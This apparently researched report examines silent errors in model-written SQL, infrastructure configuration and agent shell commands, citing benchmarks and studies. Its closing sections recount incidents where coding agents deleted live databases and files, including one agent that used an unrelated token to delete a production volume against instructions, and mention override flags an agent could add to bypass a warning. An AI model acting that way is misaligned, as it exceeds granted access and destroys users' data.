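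The database returns a number or a table whether or not the query answers the question. Developers can test a program before they use it, but nobody has a test ready for a question a manager has just thought of, and she doesn't know the answer herself. A query that only reads data can't damage the database the way a generated command to delete rows can, but the manager may still order stock or cut a budget based on a wrong result.

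### A total that counts an order twice

Suppose the shop has two orders. The first cost €100 and contains a lamp and a lampshade, and the second cost €50 and contains a wall light. A manager asks for the total value of all orders that include lighting, and the model writes:

```sql
SELECT SUM(o.total)
FROM orders AS o
JOIN order_items AS i ON i.order_id = o.order_id
WHERE i.category = 'lighting';
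```

The join pairs each order with each of its items:

| Order | Order total | Item |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | Lamp |
| 1 | 100 | Lampshade |
| 2 | 50 | Wall light |

The query adds up the order totals in this table and returns 250, but the answer is 150. If order *k* has the total *t*ₖ and *n*ₖ lighting items, the query computes

$$\sum_k n_k t_k = 2 \cdot 100 + 1 \cdot 50 = 250$$

so it counts each order once for every lighting item in it.

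All the tables and columns exist, and the totals are numbers, so the query passes the first three levels of checking. It gives the right answer when no order has more than one lighting item, so a test on such data would pass. Replacing `SUM(o.total)` with `SUM(DISTINCT o.total)` gives 150 here, but it would count two €100 orders only once. A correct query adds up the order totals without joining the orders to their items, and uses `EXISTS` to include only orders with at least one lighting item.

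### Ties, missing values and dates

A shorter query can also be wrong. The manager asks which products customers return most often, and the model sorts the products by number of returns and adds `LIMIT 1`, which keeps only the first row. If the lamp and the wall light both have 12 returns, the result leaves one of them out. The website of BIRD (*A Big Bench for Large-Scale Database Grounded Text-to-SQLs*), a widely used text-to-SQL benchmark, announced in July 2023 that the benchmark would accept answers with or without the tied rows, so a system can omit them there without losing points.

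To find customers who have never had a refund, a model might write `WHERE id NOT IN (SELECT customer_id FROM refunds)`. If even one refund has no customer number, which SQL stores as NULL, the query returns nobody. SQL treats a comparison with NULL as unknown, so the database can't confirm that any customer is absent from the list, and `WHERE` keeps only rows for which the condition is true. A manager who sees the empty result may conclude that every customer has had a refund.

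The manager also asks how much the shop refunded in November, and the model's query filters on `order_date` instead of `refund_date`. It misses refunds paid in November for October orders and includes those paid in December for November orders. The total probably looks reasonable, because most customers ask for a refund soon after they buy.

### Where the errors fall

In *GRIPS*, Mitra, Tao and colleagues (2026) examined every wrong answer a simple text-to-SQL system gave on two benchmarks and classified each by where the error first appeared. The system failed on 484 of 1,958 questions about athletes' medals and on 153 of 276 questions from BIRD.

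| Type of error | Medal questions | BIRD |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding: wrong column, value, filter, table or join | 53.9% | 64.7% |
| Operation: wrong calculation, ranking, comparison or time condition | 43.2% | 32.0% |
| No usable query or answer | 2.9% | 3.3% |

In one grounding error, the question was about high schools in Monterey, and the query looked for Monterey in the city column instead of the county column. Using the wrong date column in the shop example is also a grounding error, while losing the tie is an error in the operation.

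Only about 14 of the 484 failures and 5 of the 153 were in the last group, so nearly all of the errors were silent. Mitra and colleagues acknowledge that choosing one main cause for each failure can be subjective. They also don't name the model that produced the audited answers, and the number of failures doesn't match either of the two models in their main results. For example, GPT-5-nano's accuracy on the medal questions implies about 632 failures.

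Other studies also find many errors in filters and joins. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026) classifies 288 queries that ran but misread the question. Of these, 129 had a wrong filter, 44 had a wrong join and 31 had a wrong calculation, such as a sum or an average. Join errors were the largest group for the system that Liu, Feng and colleagues trained in *SERL-SQL* (2026), so the most common mistake depends on the system.

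Whether a query is right also depends on the database, because each product has its own dialect of SQL. For *UNIQL*, Gao, Tao and colleagues (2026) took 1,534 questions from BIRD and prepared reference queries for each in 16 dialects. Claude 4.5 Sonnet did best of the 13 models they tested, with 54.6% right on average. The table breaks down its failures in seven of the dialects.

| Dialect | Failures | Syntax or functions | Tables, columns or joins | Values or filters | Logic |
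|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQLite | 616 | 0.7% | 28.6% | 45.6% | 24.7% |
| PostgreSQL | 691 | 2.0% | 37.8% | 38.9% | 21.1% |
| MySQL | 636 | 4.9% | 28.8% | 45.1% | 20.9% |
| Oracle | 556 | 9.9% | 43.9% | 33.5% | 12.1% |
| Drill | 732 | 13.8% | 22.1% | 16.3% | 47.8% |
| Druid | 922 | 56.4% | 12.2% | 22.5% | 8.7% |
| Teradata | 955 | 57.4% | 10.4% | 21.4% | 10.9% |

Druid and Teradata are different probably because models have seen much less SQL written for them.

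### How much a grammar could remove

PICARD and later constrained decoders can stop a model from writing SQL that doesn't parse. At best, a perfect grammar for each dialect would remove all the errors in the syntax column, which make up 1,605 of the 11,136 failures (14%) across all 16 dialects. Two-thirds of these syntax errors come from Druid and Teradata. In the other 14 dialects, syntax errors account for only 6% of failures.

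If every one of these failures became a right answer, Claude's average accuracy would rise from 54.6% to 61.2%. For SQLite it would rise from 59.8% to 60.1%, and for Teradata from 37.7% to 73.5%. The real gains would be smaller, because the syntax column includes failures that appear only when the query runs, such as text that the database can't convert to a number, and because a query that newly parses may still return the wrong answer. When Mündler and colleagues enforced types in TypeScript, only about a third of the programs that newly compiled passed their tests.

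A mask that contains the database's table and column names could fix somewhat more failures, because it would also block names that don't exist. Gao and colleagues don't report how many of the errors with tables, columns or joins involve nonexistent names. Mitra and colleagues put at least one query with such a name in their last group. If that group contains all such queries, this mask could fix at most about 3% of the failures, raising accuracy by at most 0.7 points on the medal questions and 1.8 points on BIRD.

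In *TAHOE*, Chen, Song and Li (2026) tested GPT-5.5 on 113 questions for Snowflake, a commercial database, and gave it hints drawn from its earlier mistakes on the same questions. With the hints, the share of queries that Snowflake's compiler accepted rose from 96.2% to 100%, and the share of right answers rose from 62.0% to 79.4%. Even with the hints, about 21% of the queries compiled but gave a wrong answer. The hints also covered the meaning of the data, so the improvement isn't due to syntax alone, and it was smaller on new questions.

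### Accuracy in 2026

Spider, from 2018, has the easiest questions of the main benchmarks. BIRD uses larger databases with messier data, and Spider 2.0 uses company-style databases that can have hundreds of columns.

| Benchmark | System | Date | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spider | SERL-SQL | August 2026 | 89.9% |
| BIRD | Gemini-SQL2 | June 2026 | 80.0% |
| BIRD | GPT-5.5 | June 2026 | 72.8% |
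| BIRD | Claude Opus 4.6 | June 2026 | 70.9% |
| Spider 2.0, Snowflake | ReViSQL-235B | 2026 | 55.6% |
| Spider 2.0, SQLite | ReViSQL-235B | 2026 | 37.0% |

The BIRD figures come from The Decoder's *Google Research's Gemini-SQL2 tops text-to-SQL benchmarks by a wide margin*. A group of data engineers and database students scored 93.0% on the same benchmark, and GPT-4 scored 54.9% in July 2023.

SERL-SQL's result may be too high because Liu and colleagues choose among several attempts using a score that, as they define it, compares each result with the reference answer, which a real user wouldn't have. But they also list an earlier system, MARS-SQL, at 89.8%. *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering* (Zhu and Choi, 2026) introduces ReViSQL-235B, which required 128 attempts per question for its Snowflake result.

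### When the reference answer is wrong

People wrote the reference queries used to measure accuracy, and some of those queries also run and return the wrong answer, so an accuracy of 80% doesn't mean that 20% of the model's answers were wrong. In *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, Jin and Zhu (2026) had SQL experts check two test sets with the help of an AI agent. They found faults in 52.8% of the questions in BIRD Mini-Dev, a 500-question subset, and in 62.8% of the 121 Spider 2.0 questions for Snowflake that have public reference queries.

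One BIRD question asks about enrolment in grades 1 to 12, but the reference query uses a column that also includes kindergarten. A Spider 2.0 question asks for the weather near latitude 26.75 and longitude 51.5, which is in the Persian Gulf. Snowflake takes the longitude first, but the reference query gives the latitude first, so it looks up a place in Ukraine. A system that answered either question correctly would be marked wrong.

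These rates include ambiguous questions as well as wrong queries. In one corrected version of BIRD Mini-Dev, experts changed 26.5% of the reference queries.

Jin and Zhu then corrected 100 BIRD questions and rescored 16 systems. CHESS rose from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to first. Relative to the old scores, the changes ranged from a 7% loss to a 31% gain. The systems that lost points had presumably made the same mistakes as the people who wrote the reference queries.

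Zhu and Choi did the same for training data. Experts checked about 2,500 of BIRD's training questions and found an error in 61.1% of them, including a wrong reference query in 52.1%. The researchers published the corrected questions as BIRD-Platinum and used them to train the open-weight model Kimi K2.6, rewarding correct answers. They tested the trained model on a corrected version of BIRD Mini-Dev.

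| Training | Right answers |
|---|---|
| None | about 85% |
| Original BIRD training questions | about 80% |
| BIRD-Platinum | about 90% |
| BIRD-Platinum and a stricter reward | 93.8% |

Training on the uncorrected questions made the model worse because it learned to repeat their errors. This happened even though the uncorrected questions outnumbered the corrected ones by almost four to one. One error was leaving out `DISTINCT`, which removes duplicates. A model trained on the uncorrected questions used it properly in only 5 of the 30 problems that needed it.

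The objection is therefore largely right about the published scores, and the best systems probably make far fewer errors than their BIRD results suggest. But a system built on GPT-5.2 still got about 12% of the corrected questions wrong. When Zhu and Choi inspected their own model's remaining failures, 69% came from ambiguous questions where the model's query fit a different but valid reading. Such a query can still be a silent error for the person who asked, because it answers a question she didn't mean. Most of the other failures were missing filters, such as one that excludes NULL values.

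The scoring method can also reject useful answers. *Both Ends Count! Just How Good are LLM Agents at "Text-to-Big SQL"?* (2026) analysed 930 BIRD answers that had been marked wrong. In 627 of them, the result contained the expected data plus unnecessary columns. A person would ignore an extra column, but a program that reads columns by position might read the wrong one.

A benchmark can accept a wrong query because it gives the right result on the one database used for the test. During training, Zhu and Choi used VeriEQL to search for small databases on which an accepted query and the reference query would give different results. It found one for 32.8% of the accepted queries. In one case, the model's query averaged item prices instead of order totals, and the results matched only because each of the customer's orders contained a single item. The true share of wrong queries is probably lower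 than 32.8%, since some pairs of queries may differ only on data that a real database would never contain.

### What the model learns from running a query

Many text-to-SQL systems run the query and send any error message back to the model. This works well when the query fails with an error, because the message usually identifies the mistake. For example, if a query uses a column that doesn't exist, an Oracle database returns the error code ORA-00904 and the column's name. A query that returns €250 instead of €150 produces no error message, just like a correct query. The model can still check the result and notice a negative total or one in the billions, but €250 is a plausible amount.

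*Schema-Aware Localisation (SAL)* (2026) describes a system for Oracle that also gives feedback on wrong results. In one example, it tells the model that the query returned no rows instead of three and suggests checking the dates in the filter. The system needs the right answer in advance to do this. Otherwise, it has to rely on general plausibility checks, which are less precise. *Querying an astronomical database using large language models* (2026) reports that, in tests with Claude Opus 4.6, self-correction didn't fix queries that ran but were based on a misreading of the question.

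Another option is to generate several queries and choose the most common result. This fails when the model makes the same mistake repeatedly. For one 14-billion-parameter model that Liu and colleagues tested, at least one of the attempts was right for 75.0% of BIRD questions, but the most common result was right for 65.3%, so for almost one question in ten the model generated a correct query but a wrong result was more common.

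### Why an empty result is a poor warning

An empty result can be a sign of a mistake. *SafeQL* (2026) gives the example of a query that filters for "leo" when the database stores the name with different capitalisation. The database returns no rows and reports no error, though many benchmarks count an empty result as an error.

*SIRIUS-SQL* (2026) describes a system that labels a query "clean" if it runs and returns at least one row. If a query returns no rows, the system tries several repairs and accepts the first that returns any.

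But sometimes a query is right to return no rows. Suppose the manager asks which refunds exceeded the shop's limit of €500, and there were none. If the loop repaired the query by removing the condition on the amount, the query would return every refund, and this rule would accept that wrong answer in place of the right one.

Zhu and Choi changed questions in BIRD-Platinum whose correct answer was empty, because a model could earn the full reward on them with a query that always returns nothing. This is sensible for training, but a system developed only on questions with non-empty answers never encounters a case where it should accept an empty result.

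The rule also misses most wrong queries because they return rows, including those with the double-counted total, the lost tie and the wrong date column. Even a query that finds no matching data can return a row, since `COUNT` returns 0 and `SUM` returns NULL. In one of Mitra and colleagues' examples, the question was how many medals the swimmer Ilya Shymanovich had won at certain championships before 2019. The query returned 0 instead of 4, and SIRIUS-SQL's rule would label it clean. A system has to look at the data itself to find out whether a zero or an empty table is right, for instance with small extra queries like those in *PV-SQL* (2026).

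## Infrastructure configuration that validates but misses the request

In infrastructure as code, developers describe servers, storage and permissions in a configuration file, and a tool builds them. The most widely used tool is Terraform. A Terraform file lists resources, such as a storage bucket, with the settings each should have, and Terraform works out how to create them. A manager can check a query's result before acting on it, but a cloud configuration file gives her no result to check until the tool has built what it describes, and by then any mistake is live.

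### One public bucket and five gates

Suppose the shop wants to store customers' photos of damaged goods where only its staff can open them. It asks a model for a bucket on Amazon Web Services (AWS), and the model writes:

```hcl
resource "aws_s3_bucket" "photos" {
  bucket = "shop-damage-photos"
}

resource "aws_s3_bucket_public_access_block" "photos" {
  bucket                  = aws_s3_bucket.photos.id
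  block_public_policy     = false
  restrict_public_buckets = false
}

resource "aws_s3_bucket_policy" "photos" {
  bucket = aws_s3_bucket.photos.id
  policy = jsonencode({
    Version = "2012-10-17"
    Statement = [{
      Effect    = "Allow"
      Principal = "*"
      Action    = "s3:GetObject"
      Resource  = "arn:aws:s3:::shop-damage-photos/*"
    }]
  })

  depends_on = [aws_s3_bucket_public_access_block.photos]
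}
```

The second block turns off safeguards that AWS normally applies to new buckets. The third lets anyone on the internet download the photos, because `Principal = "*"` means everybody. A careful team would put this file through five checks.

| Gate | What it can detect | The public bucket |
|---|---|---|
| Format (`terraform fmt`) | Text that doesn't parse, untidy layout | Passes |
| Validate (`terraform validate`) | Invented or missing arguments, wrong types, references to undeclared resources | Passes |
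| Plan (`terraform plan`) | Missing input values, some conflicts with existing infrastructure | Passes |
| Policy scan (Checkov, Trivy and others) | Settings that break a fixed list of rules | Fails |
| Deployment (`terraform apply`) | Anything AWS rejects, such as a bucket name already in use | Passes |

The plan lists everything that Terraform would create, change or delete, so a person who reads it could notice the policy that makes the bucket public. The command succeeds because many websites need public buckets. The plan can't show values that AWS assigns only during deployment.

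The policy scan flags this bucket, but it doesn't take the shop's request into account. It would also flag a bucket of product pictures that the shop wants everyone to see, and it has no rule against storing the photos in Virginia when the shop asked for Frankfurt.

In *Interactive Clarification for Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Synthesis*, Yang, Gruizenga and colleagues (2026) found that about 90% of generated files passed Terraform's checks, up to and including the plan, whether or not they matched what the user wanted. The 300 requests were deliberately vague. In one, the user complained that the database was slow for people in other regions, and the expected answer was to split traffic between copies of the database. A model could reasonably have chosen a different solution, and none of the checks would have detected the mismatch.

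### More valid files, and more that miss the request

In *IaC Generation with LLMs*, Nekrasov, Fossati and colleagues (2025) measured how often valid files miss more precise requests. They tested GPT-4o on 458 requests from IaC-Eval, a public set of Terraform tasks for AWS. The first stage of validation used software that imitates AWS to test whether Terraform could produce a plan from each file. The second checked the file against rules written for that request, such as which resources it must contain.

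Without help, GPT-4o mostly failed the first stage. Only 12 of its 774 errors at that stage concerned syntax or formatting, so enforcing a grammar would have prevented very few. The most common error, with 326 cases, was using an argument that Terraform doesn't allow. The researchers found no record that 309 of these arguments had ever existed.

They then added Terraform's documentation to the prompt, first as the five most relevant passages and then from a graph that links each resource to its arguments. The last three rows of the table show refinements of the graph. These runs used 457 of the requests.

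| Method | Technically valid | Valid and matched the request | Valid but missed it | Share of valid files that missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No documentation | 170 | 124 | 46 | 27.1% |
| Relevant passages | 321 | 240 | 81 | 25.2% |
| Graph | 367 | 267 | 100 | 27.2% |
| Graph with optional settings | 385 | 285 | 100 | 26.0% |
| Graph with rewritten descriptions | 380 | 286 | 94 | 24.7% |
| Graph with links between resources | 367 | 276 | 91 | 24.8% |

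Overall success rose from 27.1% to 62.6% with rewritten descriptions. The technical success rate for this method was 83.2%, and 75.3% of the valid files matched the request. The abstract mislabels the 75.3% as the technical success rate. In one place, the paper also gives the final overall figure as 60.4%, which is the result for the method in the last row of the table.

The documentation helped a great deal but hardly changed the share of valid files that missed the request. With rewritten descriptions, loud failures fell from 287 to 77, while silent errors rose from 46 to 94. By the same break-even calculation as for the shop's refunds, this saves money if a silent error costs less than about 4.4 times as much as a loud failure. A silent error that exposes customers' photos in a public bucket probably costs far more than that.

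Nekrasov and colleagues classified 42 intent errors in the files written without documentation:

| Intent error | Number |
|---|---|
| A resource of the wrong kind | 14 |
| A necessary resource left out | 12 |
| An outdated resource | 10 |
| The right resource with the wrong settings | 6 |

Some of these errors are debatable. One user wanted a "serverless" cluster for MSK, a message-streaming service, with three broker nodes, and GPT-4o wrote an ordinary cluster. Users can't set the number of brokers in a serverless cluster, so the request was contradictory. GPT-4o also left out the setting `tier="WebServer"` in one file, but Terraform uses that value by default, so the file would have created what the user asked for. Outdated resources often still work too. The researchers had already corrected 117 of the 458 sets of rules because they contained errors or were too strict. The true share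 of misses is probably somewhat below a quarter.

### Newer models reach the later gates

*Verifier-First Evaluation of Agentic LLMs for Infrastructure-as-Code Generation* (Jouini, 2026) tested a newer model on 186 of these tasks, with updated software and further corrections to the rules. The last column gives the share of files with a working plan that still missed the request.

| Model | Failed validate | Failed plan | Missed the request | Right | Share that missed |
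|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 144 | 7 | 9 | 26 | 26% |
| GPT-4o | 76 | 15 | 18 | 77 | 19% |
| GPT-5.4 | 28 | 14 | 28 | 116 | 19% |

GPT-5.4 got many more files right than GPT-4o, but it also produced more silent errors. Jouini calls this "failure promotion", because files that would once have failed an early gate now reach a later one.

Documentation helped more here than in the earlier study. When GPT-4o could look things up while writing, 140 of its files had a working plan, of which 131 were right and 9 (6%) missed the request. A similar lookup tool reduced Qwen's share only from 26% to about 20%. Jouini also found that Qwen did better when it ran its own searches than when it received passages in advance, which may explain part of the difference between the studies.

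GPT-4o then got up to three retries with feedback from the gates. This raised the number of correct files to 157, but it also raised the number that missed the request from 9 to 14. When Jouini put the rules for each request in the prompt, only 3 files missed the request. Jouini concludes that most of the remaining errors came from missing information rather than a lack of ability. That seems right, but a real user would have to write the rules first.

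A model that edits existing infrastructure code has more to get wrong. In *SWE-InfraBench* (2026), 89% of Mistral Large's edits had the right format and fitted into the project, but only 14% passed the benchmark's tests. Some of the edits that fitted but didn't pass may have failed with a visible error, so the gap between the two figures can't be read as the rate of silent errors.

### What only deployment can catch

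*Deployability-Centric Infrastructure-as-Code Generation* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, on 153 tasks in CloudFormation, AWS's own configuration language, and deployed the generated files to a real AWS test account. On average, about 25% of the files deployed on the first attempt. Of the files with correct syntax, 42.7% failed during deployment. For instance, a file can name a server image that AWS has since withdrawn, and a syntax checker cannot detect this.

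The most common error was a parameter without a value. Sometimes the user hadn't given the value, such as an email address for alerts, and the model left it blank. A blank is much like an escape value, and the deployment stops with a message that names the parameter. In other cases the models made up a value. AWS rejects an invented network name, but a deployment with an invented email address can succeed, and the shop never gets its alerts.

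Error messages helped the models fix most of the failed deployments. Claude 3.5's deployment success rate rose from 30% to 95.5% within 15 attempts. When an engineer also gave advice, all six models exceeded 90% within 25 attempts.

The researchers then took 51 randomly chosen tasks and checked the last version of each file against an expert's list of requirements. On average, 58.8% of the files had all the required resources, 40.5% had all the required settings, and only 25.2% had both. Many files therefore deployed successfully but missed at least one requirement.

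This is far below the agreement of roughly 75% that Nekrasov and colleagues found among valid files. The CloudFormation tasks were larger, with seven resources on average instead of four, so there was more to miss. The result also depends on how many details the expert treated as required, including details a user may not have mentioned.

### What a failed policy scan means

*Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform* (Vargas, Mansilha and Kreutz, 2026) reports on seven models that each wrote 510 Terraform files for 17 tasks involving storage, encryption keys and networks. The prompts came in three versions: one that didn't mention security, one that gave general security advice, and one that named scanner rules and the settings they require. The table covers the four models with the most valid files. The scanner results are for valid files written with the most detailed prompt.

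| Model | Passed validate | Passed Checkov | Passed Trivy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 85.3% | 1.4% | 16.4% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 80.4% | 23.1% | 92.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.6% | 1.9% | 79.2% |
| WizardCoder 33B | 77.8% | 0% | 0.8% |

Checkov and Trivy scanned the same files, but Gemini's pass rate was 1.9% with Checkov and 79.2% with Trivy. A file passed Checkov only if it had no findings, while it could pass Trivy with findings below medium severity. Requiring zero findings is very strict. In the CloudFormation study, the files satisfied 75.3% of the individual Checkov rules, but only 8.4% of files satisfied every rule that applied to them. If a file has an independent 75.3% chance of satisfying each of nine rules, it satisfies all nine only about 8% of the time.

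Checkov may also require things the user doesn't want. The two rules that files failed most often require a notification when something in a bucket changes and a second copy of the bucket in another region. The shop didn't ask for either, and the copy would cost money. A private bucket without them does what the shop wanted but still fails the scan, so a failed scan doesn't show that a file missed the request.

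This objection is weaker for the detailed prompt, which did ask for specific rules. GPT-5.4's files still almost never passed Checkov, although some failures may involve rules that the prompt didn't list. With Trivy, 51 of its files passed after general advice but only 24 after the detailed prompt. Vargas and colleagues explain that the extra detail led GPT-5.4 to write more complicated files, with links between resources that Trivy couldn't resolve. Some of these failures may therefore come from Trivy's limitations.

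The results from prompts that didn't mention security are harder to excuse. At the most detailed level, 4 of Claude's 134 files passed Trivy without security advice, and 102 passed with general advice. A short reminder made a large difference, as it did for the application code that Wu and colleagues tested.

Files written by people fail these scans too. *Compared to What?* (Shaw, 2026) ran the scanners Checkov, Trivy and KICS on 634 files written by people and 1,196 written by models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Among files of similar size, the models' files had 3.2 to 3.9 times as many findings per resource as the people's files.

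But 52 of Shaw's 100 prompts explicitly asked for something insecure, such as a server with an open port for remote login. A model gets a finding for following such a prompt. Without these prompts, the ratio was still between 2.4 and 4.2, depending on the model and how one classifies the prompts. Shaw's software also undercounted the resources in CloudFormation and Kubernetes files, which may inflate the ratio. Only 10 to 15 prompts left security entirely unspecified, too few to measure what models do by default.

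### Kubernetes and what a clean scan misses

Kubernetes runs and supervises applications across many servers, and developers configure it with files called manifests. In *A Comparison of Kubernetes Compliance Standards and Configuration Scanners*, Krieger, Gierlinger and colleagues (2026) tested ten scanners on 241 manifests, each with one deliberate fault. The faults covered 79 security recommendations. No scanner did better than KICS, which detected violations of 54.4% of the recommendations. Trivy detected violations of 53.2% and Checkov 38.0%. People designed these faults, so the test doesn't measure the errors that models make, but it does show that many faults can pass a scan undetected.

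The scanners also differed in their severity ratings. When a manifest didn't make a container's main file system read-only, one scanner rated the problem as informative and another as critical. A team that blocks only critical findings would accept or reject the same manifest depending on which scanner it used.

Some studies of automatic repair use these scanners to define success. *Kubernetes Misconfigurations in the Wild* (2026) counts a manifest as corrected if it fits the Kubernetes schema and no longer triggers the scanners' rules. A model could pass this test by deleting a feature that the application needs. *TerraProbe* (2026) applied more checks to 96 Terraform repairs by Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The repair removed the targeted finding in 83.3% of cases, but only 39.6% of the repaired files produced a plan and 10.4% had no findings left. The study used made-up credentials for planning,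 which may explain some of the failures to produce a plan.

Even a working application can have the wrong configuration. In *Specification-Driven DevOps for Multi-Service Environments*, Grynets, Fursov and colleagues (2026) removed the deployment files from three applications and had a model rewrite them from the remaining code. The files were for Docker Compose, which starts several connected programs together. All three applications ran and gave the right responses, one of them after a version update. But the model had left out the separation between internal networks and the limits on which ports outsiders can reach. Application code that shows which port a database uses doesn't necessarily show who should be able to connect to it.

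## Valid commands that damaged live systems

Terraform can show a plan before it changes anything, but most shell commands take effect immediately. (A shell is a program that runs commands entered as text.) Coding agents do much of their work in a shell. The model writes a command, the agent's software runs it and adds the output to the model's context, and the model writes the next command.

What a command does depends on the system it runs on. Suppose the shop keeps a copy of its database for testing and asks an agent to empty the copy's order table. `DELETE FROM orders;` is the right command if the agent is connected to the copy, and a disaster if it is connected to the live database. Let *f*(*c*, *s*) be the state of the system after the command *c* runs in the state *s*. The agent chooses *c* for the state it assumes, *ŝ*, so that

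$$f(c, \hat{s}) = \text{what the user asked for}$$

but the shop gets *f*(*c*, *s*). A parser or type checker reads only *c*, which is the same in both cases. A lookup of names reads a little of *s*, but both databases have a table called `orders`.

When *ŝ* differs from *s* in a way that matters, the agent is acting on a false belief about the system. "False belief" here means only that the agent's commands would have been right in a different situation, whether or not a model believes things as people do.

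### Files that were not where the agent expected

In July 2025, Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, had Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, move some files into a new folder. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178*, the command to create the folder failed, but the agent continued as if the folder existed. Gupta's analysis, as the AI Incident Database relays it, is that the Windows `move` command renames a file when its destination doesn't exist. Here is the same mistake with three of the shop's photos:

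```
mkdir archive
move a.jpg archive
move b.jpg archive
move c.jpg archive
```

If the first line fails, the second renames `a.jpg` to `archive`. The third replaces that file with `b.jpg`, and the fourth replaces it with `c.jpg`. All but the last of the files are lost. When Gupta asked the agent to undo the moves, it searched for the files in a folder that had never existed. Listing the folder's contents before the first move would have shown that the folder didn't exist.

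The explanation is uncertain. A commenter in a Hacker News discussion copied on frontpage quotes Gupta as writing that he had "almost zero knowledge" of the Windows tool and had used AI for the analysis. ITPro's *The Replit vibe coding incident* notes that Gupta has since deleted his GitHub post, although the AI Incident Database still links to what it calls a purported record of the session.

A much larger loss in September 2026 also began with a folder that wasn't what it seemed. A developer asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to refresh a mirror, or second copy, of a project on a Windows computer. According to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*, the task was part of a larger repair of software for analysing stock options.

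*«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* (Antipov, 2026) reports that the existing script couldn't update the mirror in place, so the agent wrote another script to delete the old copy first. The mirror contained 614 junctions, which look like ordinary folders but lead to folders elsewhere on the disk. The script left the junctions in place but followed them and deleted the files they led to in the live project.

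Windows allowed the deletions because a program may delete files through a junction if it has permission to delete those files. The script's log lists 55,550 deletions. The developer attributes 7,332 to the old mirror and the other 48,218 to the live project, where they took 103 seconds. The script also damaged the folder in which Git stores the project's history, and the developer had no up-to-date copy on another server. The script had finished by the time the agent reported that it had broken something.

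Before deleting each file, the script could have checked that the file's real location was inside the mirror. That check would have stopped 87% of the deletions, including all those in the live project. Nobody has independently confirmed the developer's figures, and the Reddit post that reported them is gone, according to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*.

### Live systems mistaken for disposable ones

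In July 2026, a developer reworking the comparison pages of a personal website connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the site's live database, with permission to run commands and fix problems by itself. Antipov (2026) recounts in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame") that the agent ran `prisma migrate diff`, which compares two versions of a database's structure. For this comparison, the database tool Prisma can use a shadow database, which it empties and rebuilds. The agent gave the live database's address in the option `--shadow-database-url`.

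Prisma therefore emptied the live database and began to rebuild it from an outdated set of instructions. All 22 tables lost their contents, including user accounts, reviews and almost 130 entries about software tools. Two of the tables themselves disappeared because the old instructions didn't mention them. Backups and other sources supplied only part of the data, and the developer had to rebuild and refill the site.

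This is the same mistake as the shop's refund to C-10428. The option takes a database address, and the agent supplied a working one. A program could have caught the mistake by comparing the shadow database's address with the live database's and stopping if they matched.

Prisma, the company behind the tool, describes another case in which a request about a single field ended with 87 deleted tables. A settings file pointed to the live database, and nothing in the tool checked this. The tool does stop with a warning when no person is present to confirm a dangerous command. But the error message also lists the options that override the warning, `--force` and `--accept-data-loss`, and an agent trying to complete its task can add them.

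In February 2026, Alexey Grigorev lost the infrastructure of DataTalks.Club, a site for technical courses, while deploying website changes with Terraform from a new laptop. Terraform keeps a state file that lists everything it manages. Without that file, Terraform did not detect the existing servers and created duplicates that needed cleaning up. Once Claude Code had the state file, it ran `terraform destroy` to start again properly, according to Tom's Hardware. The file also listed the live course platform, so the command deleted two websites and their database.

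The command was valid and the state file was accurate. The error, according to Fortune (2026), was a false belief about which resources were real and which were safe to delete. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, Grigorev reports that the database held 2.5 years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries, and that the automatic snapshots disappeared with it. Amazon's support staff restored the database in about 24 hours, after he had moved to a support plan that adds 10% to his bill.

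Someone who compared the list of resources to delete with the list of duplicates would have noticed the course database. Grigorev explains, in a passage quoted in the discussion thread *I dropped our production database and now pay 10% more for AWS* (2026), that he let Claude Code run the plan and then apply it instead of reviewing the plan himself.

Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* reports a similar error in August, when the agent mistook a developer's home directory for a temporary backup.

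### PocketOS and the nine-second deletion

The best-documented case has more than one cause. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* describes an incident at PocketOS, which makes software that car rental companies use for reservations and customer records. Jer Crane, the company's founder, wrote the account. On Friday, 24 April 2026, an agent was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a separate setup for testing. It ran into a mismatch in login credentials and tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of disk storage. It found an access token in an unrelated file and sent the hosting company a request containing `volumeDelete` and the identifier of the volume, which held the live database.

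Press reports disagree about who made the software. Mallett (2026) writes in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* that Anthropic operates Cursor. According to Crane's post, Cursor was the coding tool and Anthropic made the model it was running, Claude Opus 4.6. The hosting company, Railway, confirms its part in the incident in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

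When Crane asked the agent to explain, it said it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and hadn't checked whether the environments shared the volume. This fits the command, but it is weaker evidence than a log. A model explains its past actions by reading the conversation and continuing it, so its explanation may be plausible without giving the real cause. In the July case, by contrast, the command itself shows the false belief, because Prisma treats any address it receives there as disposable.

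If the volume had belonged only to staging, as the agent believed, the deletion would not have affected the live data and would have done much less harm. It would still have been wrong, because nobody had asked the agent to delete anything and its instructions prohibited destructive actions without an explicit request.

Railway's interface accepted the request because the token was genuine and the command was well formed. Abdelwahab explains that the company treats such a request the same way whether it comes from a deployment script or an agent. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and didn't know that it could delete volumes. He writes that every Railway token has full permissions. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, but concedes that the process for creating a token didn't make that choice obvious. Each company has a reason to blame the other, but they agree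 that this token could do far more than its job required.

They also disagreed about the backups. Crane believed the backups had been deleted along with the volume, and he restored the service from a copy that was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars, and the rental companies had no record of them. He helped the companies reconstruct their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway also kept disaster backups elsewhere and later recovered the data. Tom's Hardware describes the recovery as apparently complete, and Abdelwahab writes that PocketOS has all its data back.

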